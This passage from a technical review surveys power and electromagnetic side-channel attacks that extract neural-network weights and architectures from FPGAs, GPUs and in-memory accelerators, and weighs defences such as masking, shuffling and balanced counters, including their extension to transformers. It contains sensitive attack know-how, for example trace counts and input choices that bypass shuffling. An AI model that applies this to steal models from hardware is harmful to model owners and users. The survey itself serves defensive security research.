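That estimate depended on the order staying secret, but the division in the shuffling program revealed it. The hardened version that Puškáč and colleagues published in 2025 disguises the numbers in the division. Suppose the program draws the random number 12 to pick one of seven positions. The original program divides 12 by 7, and an attacker could read the remainder, 5, from the trace. The new program stores a secret pair such as 3 and 5, whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. It multiplies 12 by 3, adds a random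 multiple of 7 such as 28, and divides the result, 64, by 7, which leaves 1. It then multiplies this remainder by 5, without using a division, to get the position, 5. An attacker who reads the division sees only 64, 7 and 1.

The hardened version takes 4% to 10% longer than a network with no protection. In a test on a neuron with seven inputs, the attack on the unprotected network needed a few hundred traces. Against the shuffled network, 50,000 traces revealed the weight's sign but were not enough for the attack to succeed. By the usual rule, an attack on a network with seven possible positions should take 49 times as many traces, or roughly 10,000 to 25,000. The other six products probably made the attack harder by adding noise.

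An attacker who chooses the inputs may be able to bypass the shuffling. If every input but one is zero, the neuron's final sum is the same whatever the order of the multiplications, and the attacker can target that sum instead of the multiplication. Puškáč and colleagues note that the original shuffling design included a safeguard against such inputs, and they set the other inputs to 0.5 in their own test.

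Such inputs might also work against MACPruning, because skipping a zero pixel doesn't change the sum. The attacker would lose only the traces in which the chip skipped the target pixel. The number of traces needed would then rise by a small fixed factor instead of growing exponentially from one weight to the next. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Balancing the power draw

Dual-rail logic, which MaskedNet used to hide its sign bit, is meant to make every operation draw the same power. The output is exact, but the wires for a bit and its opposite must draw equal current, which is hard to achieve on an FPGA.

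A different approach represents each number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers. *Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks* (2026) reports that this did not change a small image network's accuracy on an FPGA but made CPA at most three times harder. The remainders involve no random numbers, so an attacker can predict them if the divisors are known.

Mir and colleagues combined shuffling with a balanced circuit to protect an in-memory accelerator, which multiplies inside the memory that holds the weights. In a binarised network, each multiplication produces a 0 or a 1, and a counter adds up the 1s. An ordinary counter leaks because it changes only when it receives a 1, and the number of bits that flip depends on the count. Counting from 3 to 4, for example, flips three bits (011 to 100).

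Their counter goes up by 1 for each 1 and alternately up and down by 1 for the 0s, so it changes at every step. For the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, it goes through 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. An odd number of 0s leaves it one too high, so the circuit subtracts 1 at the end and gets the correct count, 3. The counter uses Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ in exactly one bit, so every step flips one bit. The circuit also reads the results in groups of eight, in an order that changes at random.

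They also applied BoMaNet's masking scheme to the same circuit, which gives a rare comparison of masking and hiding from a common baseline. In a 40-nanometre chip design, the overheads were:

| | Area | Power | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced counter with shuffling | 37% | 51.2% | 0% |
| Masking | 470% | 683% | 3% |

Both overheads are percentages of a very small circuit, which uses only 193 lookup tables (LUTs) and 26 flip-flops on an FPGA. They would be smaller as percentages of a whole accelerator, including the memory. The defence also reduced the network's accuracy by 0.48% because the output was still in Gray code. Adding a decoder would make the output exact.

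Mir and colleagues' security estimate is much too optimistic. They reason that each of the 16 groups has eight possible orders, so all 16 match in only about 4 out of 10¹⁵ cases, and that the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of this probability. But an attack on one group doesn't need the other 15 to match. The right order comes up one time in eight, so the attack takes 64 times as many traces, or 288,000. The balanced counter lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from 4.6 to 0.67, which would roughly double that number under the noise rule. Their failed attack with 1 million traces is therefore better evidence than the formula.

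An attacker could also target the counter's value at the end of each group of eight bits. This value depends on the number of 1s but not on their order, so shuffling doesn't hide it. Flipping one bit at every step should make the value hard to see, but Mir and colleagues do not report testing such an attack.

### Adding noise to masking

Combining the defences could make an attack much harder than using either alone. By the noise rule, if approximation cuts a small SNR to a quarter, an attack on an unmasked design needs 4 times as many traces, and an attack on a first-order masked one needs 16 times as many. With k = 4 and an original SNR of 0.01, the numbers are:

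| | Original SNR | A quarter of the SNR |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| First-order masking | 163,000 | 2.6 million |

At the speed at which Dubey and colleagues recorded BoMaNet's traces, 163,000 would take about 14 hours and 2.6 million about nine days.

MaskedNet's measurements fit the rule reasonably well. The first-order attack took 200 traces with the masks switched off, which corresponds to an SNR of about 0.09. At that SNR, the rule predicts that a second-order attack on the masked design needs 2,500 traces, and the actual attack needed 3,700. Reducing the SNR to a quarter of that value would raise the prediction to about 35,000, or 14 times as many. The increase is slightly less than 16-fold because the SNR is not very small.

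Researchers have studied this effect for masking and shuffling in cryptography. *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling* (Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues, 2022) describes shuffling as imitating noise and masking as amplifying it. It also reports that the combination needs a minimum level of physical noise, below which masking alone is the better choice.

The 16-fold increase for masking combined with approximate arithmetic is inferred from the noise rule, not measured. It holds only if the approximation weakens the signal itself. If the attack takes more traces only because the attacker assumed exact arithmetic, masking has no extra noise to amplify.

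### What could go wrong

Approximation can cause larger errors when the chip works on shares. Some approximate multipliers produce errors proportional to the size of the number, and a share is often much larger than the number it hides. Suppose a chip works modulo 32,768 and splits 100 into 20,000 and 12,868. If an operation makes both shares 1% too large, they become 20,200 and 12,997, which recombine to 429. Without masking, the same error would have turned 100 into 101.

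Timing errors, which affect long carries first, would probably also become more common. Shares are spread evenly over the word's whole range, so adding them produces long carries more often than adding small numbers does. An error in the top bit of one share also changes the sign bit of the result.

These techniques can weaken masking as well as degrade the output. The masked AND gates in ModuloNET rely on a register that stores a product only after the circuit has XORed it with a random bit. If the random bit arrives late, the register may store the product XORed with an old random bit, or with none. The security proof assumes that signals settle before the clock ticks, so it no longer applies. Lowering the voltage without causing errors would avoid this problem, but in the FPGA example, running at 0.70 volts would multiply the number of traces needed for an attack by only about 1.5 without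 masking and 2.3 with it.

Random skipping combines even less well with masking. The chip has to skip the same operation for both shares, because a leftover share would add a random number to the sum. Both shares are therefore present or absent together, so masking doesn't amplify the effect of skipping. If the attacker's expected sequence occurs in one trace out of eight, the attack needs 64 times as many traces with or without masking. An attacker who recognises the skipped operations, as in *Double Strike*, wouldn't need the extra traces.

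Shuffling can do better because the chip can process the two sets of shares in different orders and still get the right sum. Azouaoui and colleagues found that shuffling pairs of shares together multiplies the attacker's work by the number of operations, while shuffling each set separately can raise that factor to the power of the number of shares. With 1,024 neurons and two shares, the factor can rise from 1,024 to about a million. BoMaNet's shuffled version uses one order for both shares, so it gets only the smaller benefit.

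Combined defences can still fail. Ngo, Dubrova and Johansson broke a post-quantum encryption program that used both first-order masking and shuffling (*A side-channel attack on a masked and shuffled software implementation of Saber*, 2023). They trained neural networks on profiling traces, then recovered a session key from 257 traces, though each trace had to be repeated, and the number of repetitions depended on the implementation.

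Reduced precision is the one form of approximation that designers already combine with masking. BoMaNet and ModuloNET run binarised networks, whose weights are one bit each, and mask the remaining arithmetic exactly. The approximation happens during training, before the chip splits any values into shares, so it can't make the shares inconsistent. It adds little noise for masking to amplify, but it reduces how much arithmetic the chip has to mask.

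## Do the findings hold for large, highly parallel chips?

BoMaNet and ModuloNET perform one addition per clock cycle, and the microcontrollers used to test MACPruning perform one multiply-accumulate (MAC) at a time. A graphics chip (GPU) or datacentre accelerator performs thousands at once. This parallelism can hide a weight or expose it, depending largely on whether the MACs that run together share an input or a weight.

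### Many neurons, one input

Brosch and colleagues studied a row of MAC units that each compute a different neuron in the same layer. In every cycle, each unit multiplies the same 8-bit input by its own 8-bit weight. The attacker measures the power draw of the whole chip and guesses the weights of one unit, so the power used by the other units acts as noise.

This noise depends on the same input as the signal. If the input is 0, no running sum changes and the whole row draws little power. Most other inputs flip bits in every unit. The total power therefore follows a pattern common to all the units, and a wrong guess can match that pattern better than the right guess does. Collecting more traces averages out random noise but doesn't remove this pattern.

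In simulations without any other noise, the correlation for the right weight was 1 with a single unit. It fell quickly as the number of units, n, increased, and then levelled off. Brosch and colleagues describe the fall as

ρ = a · e^(−bn) + c,

where a, b and c depend on which MAC the attacker targets. For the eighth MAC, c is 0.39, so the correlation stays well above zero however many units run. (The formula is a rough fit. For a single unit it gives 0.68 instead of 1.) The attack fails because some wrong guesses reach even higher correlations. This happened at about 10 units when the attacker targeted the first MAC, and at about 15 for later ones.

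On a real FPGA, the limit was lower. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to find the first two weights together, although the correlation for the right pair (0.79) was only slightly higher than for the best wrong pair (0.77). With eight or more units, no correct guess had the highest correlation, even with 100,000 traces. Chance produces correlations of only about 0.003 with that many traces, so recording more would probably not have helped.

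Brosch and colleagues conclude that designs of this kind with more than 15 units don't need masking against attacks that measure total power consumption. They make an exception for local electromagnetic measurement, in which a small probe close to the chip picks up only a few units. For such an attack to work, the probe would have to isolate 15 or fewer units in theory, and four or fewer on their FPGA. They recommend considering masking if these attacks are a concern.

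The experiments show only that guessing one unit's weights at a time fails. This is much weaker than a security proof, because the total power may still contain information about the weights. An attacker could try to predict several units together, although four units with 8-bit weights already have about 4 billion combinations at each step. The conclusion also applies only to units that share an input. If each unit has its own input, as in some systolic arrays (grids of units that pass numbers to their neighbours), the other units produce independent noise, which an attacker can average out with more traces.

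Parallelism also limits shuffling. A chip that computes all the neurons in a layer at once has no neuron order to shuffle, so it can shuffle only the order in which it processes the inputs.

### Many inputs, one weight

GPUs often use the same weight in several calculations at once. In a convolution, for example, many threads can multiply one weight by different parts of the image.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two small NVIDIA GPUs made for devices such as drones and cameras. They assumed an attacker who knows the network's architecture, has an identical device for profiling, and can open the target and place an electromagnetic probe inside. The network was a version of EfficientNet, a standard image classifier, with random weights.

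| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record traces | 10 days | 1 day |

On the Jetson Nano, the probe sat between two capacitors in the power-supply circuit rather than above the cores. Current for much of the GPU probably passes there, so the probe is unlikely to have isolated a handful of cores. This suggests that the limit of 15 units doesn't apply to GPUs.

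Adding threads made little difference to the number of traces needed. When the Orin Nano processed 16 images at once instead of one, the first layer's threads increased from 512 to 7,232, but the traces needed increased only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The chip can run only a limited number of threads at the same time, so most of the extra ones wait.

Recovering a whole network would be far more work. In the deeper layers on the Orin Nano, each step of the sum combines four weights, so an attacker has to try about 4 billion combinations or find inputs that cancel out three of the four. Even a weight that can be attacked alone takes about five minutes to calculate on one GPU. In a talk also titled *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) estimated that extracting 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000. At the same rate, extracting a language model with a billion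 weights would cost $10 million to $12 million.

*Kraken*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, used the parallelism to make the attack more efficient. It targeted the Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU built for multiplying matrices. The earlier attack predicted the power of a single thread. The new one added up the predicted power for 16 simultaneously computed results that depended on the same weight, so calculations that had been noise became part of the signal. This recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. Combining three of these groups of 16 from the same trace reduced the number of traces needed for one weight to about 10,000. The attacker had to choose the inputs so that only one weight affected each result.

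*Kraken* also tested a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B, with the antenna a metre away behind glass. In each of three matrices, the researchers assumed they already knew seven weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After 2 million traces, the right weight ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They describe this attack as not yet practical.

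Datacentre GPUs contain many more processing blocks than the Jetson chips. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to locate each block and might need several probes, but they did not test this.

### Leaks from other accelerators

In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay recovered a network's structure, but not its weights, from NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design that NVIDIA uses in some Jetson boards. They had physical access and measured the power draw of an FPGA running the smallest version of NVDLA alongside a Linux system, which added noise. They trained neural networks to infer features such as convolution filter size from the power traces. On LeNet, a small image classifier, these networks were over 95% accurate.

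Parallelism helped the attacker here too. This version of NVDLA runs up to eight filters at once, and its power draw rises with the number running. A layer with 20 filters runs in batches of eight, eight and four, so an attacker can count the batches and estimate the size of the last one from its power draw. The weights may be hard to recover from total power because NVDLA sends the same input to all its MAC units, as Brosch and colleagues found for their design. Gupta and colleagues did not try to recover NVDLA's weights.

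An attacker can also recover weights without touching the chip. In *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors*, Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues put a sensor circuit on the same FPGA as a binarised network. Another customer might do the same on a shared FPGA in a datacentre. The sensor sends a clock signal through a chain of small delay elements. When the network draws more power, the supply voltage dips and the signal passes fewer elements in the same time. Using known inputs, the researchers recovered three weights from 25,000 sensor traces, compared with 400 traces when they used an oscilloscope.

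The attack would be much harder on a realistic accelerator. The researchers ran 256 identical copies of the MAC unit to strengthen the signal, whereas the units in a real accelerator would mostly do different calculations. The copies make the signal 256 times as strong and its variance about 65,000 times as large, so with one copy and the same noise, the attack would need about 1.6 billion traces. The researchers also used a laboratory board instead of a cloud service, and started the sensor at the same moment as the calculation.

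Meyers (2026) points out in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* that many remote attacks used simplified accelerators. On more realistic ones, Meyers used on-chip sensors to learn how the design shares its hardware between neurons and to reconstruct private images and audio. These attacks recovered the design and the data rather than the weights.

In-memory accelerators add up many products at once in a tree of adders next to the stored weights. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees*, recovered every 4-bit weight in a simulated design by choosing inputs that switched off all but one or two weights. They first used the power draw to sort the weights by the number of 1s in their binary form. To distinguish weights with the same number of 1s, they added a known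 weight and measured the power draw again. For example, 7, 11, 13 and 14 all have three 1s, but adding 1 gives 8, 12, 14 and 15, which have one, two, three and four 1s.

Choosing the inputs in this way removes the protection that comes from adding many products at once. But the attacker must be able to set the accelerator's inputs directly. The simulation also had no noise and covered only a small part of a full chip. The design it was based on has 64 adder trees, and if they all receive the same inputs, the total power would reflect 64 weights even with a single input switched on.

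### What masking a transformer would require

A limited search found no masking or approximation-based defence tested on a datacentre chip or a transformer. Large language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to relate each token (a word or word fragment) to the others.

Attacks on transformers have begun to appear. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, and held an electromagnetic probe close to its processor. After profiling the device, they identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model had generated. The attack reveals private text rather than the model's weights, which are public. The researchers suggested masking or randomising the order of calculations as defences but built neither.

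Floating-point arithmetic is the first obstacle. In the version of Llama that *Kraken* attacked, the GPU multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers and adds the products in a 32-bit format. To add two such numbers, the circuit has to line up their digits by shifting one of them. The shift distance depends on both numbers, so masking has to keep it secret too. The main part of a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits, and shifting it by a secret distance takes five rounds of 24 masked switches. Each switch needs a masked AND gate, so a single shift takes 120 masked AND gates and 120 random bits if none are reused, whereas adding whole numbers in arithmetic shares requires neither.

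Quantised models avoid much of this because they do most of their multiplications with whole numbers. But a GPU built for 8-bit multiplication isn't suited to masking. The shares have to wrap around at the same limit as the final sum, so if the sum has 32 bits, each 8-bit input becomes two 32-bit shares. The GPU would have to process each share in four 8-bit pieces, which takes eight multiplications instead of one. If the weights are also split, the number rises to 40. This rough count leaves out the extra additions, but it is far more than the fourfold increase on a processor that multiplies 32-bit numbers directly.

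Attention adds multiplications between two secret numbers. As *Amulet* (2025) sets out, it computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where Q, K and V are tables of numbers computed from the tokens using three sets of weights, and d is a fixed size. In an ordinary layer, a designer can choose to mask only the inputs. In attention, Q and K both come from earlier masked calculations, so multiplying them takes four products of shares and fresh random numbers, as in a masked AND gate. The result contains a score for every pair of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, that is up to a million scores each time the model applies attention.

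Softmax then turns the scores for each token into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(s)ᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

The chip can't compute the exponential by applying it to each share and multiplying the results, even though e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b, because the shares wrap around. If the chip splits a score of 2 into 200 and 58 modulo 256, the product is e^258 instead of e². The chip would need a masked lookup table or an approximate formula for the exponential, followed by a masked division. Programs also usually subtract the highest score first to keep the numbers small, which requires masked comparisons.

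Researchers who run networks on encrypted data have a similar problem, since their methods handle addition and multiplication much more easily than exponentials. *Power-Softmax* (2024) compares three polynomial substitutes for softmax. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, the fastest took 52 seconds and the others 662 and 1,372. A polynomial would suit masking too, because shares also support addition and multiplication, but the running times would differ, and replacing softmax changes the network's outputs.

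Shuffling would be easier to add. *Amulet* uses the fact that reordering the rows and columns of scores before softmax only reorders the results. A chip could therefore process the scores in a random order and then restore the original order, changing the results only by floating-point rounding.

Masking might also be less reliable on a large chip. Heat and circuit size affected how soon masked FPGA designs leaked, and a datacentre chip is much larger than those FPGAs and can run hot for long periods. Nobody appears to have measured whether shares stay independent under those conditions.

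### Approximation in a transformer

Random skipping would probably protect a transformer less than it protects the networks researchers have tested it on. A transformer applies the same weights to every token in a prompt, so each trace contains many uses of each weight. If the chip skipped each use half the time, it would skip all ten uses of a weight in a ten-token prompt in only about one trace in a thousand. An attacker who could recognise the skipped operations would have about five uses of each weight per trace to combine.

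Softmax can also magnify arithmetic errors. Raising one score by 0.7 doubles e^(s), and with it that token's influence relative to the others. An error that affects all the scores equally cancels out, but timing errors are unlikely to be so uniform.

One wrong token can also change the rest of a language model's answer, because the model adds each token it generates to its input before choosing the next one. The accuracy losses of a few percentage points in image classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how well a language model would work with the same hardware errors. Testing this would require comparing long answers as well as single predictions.
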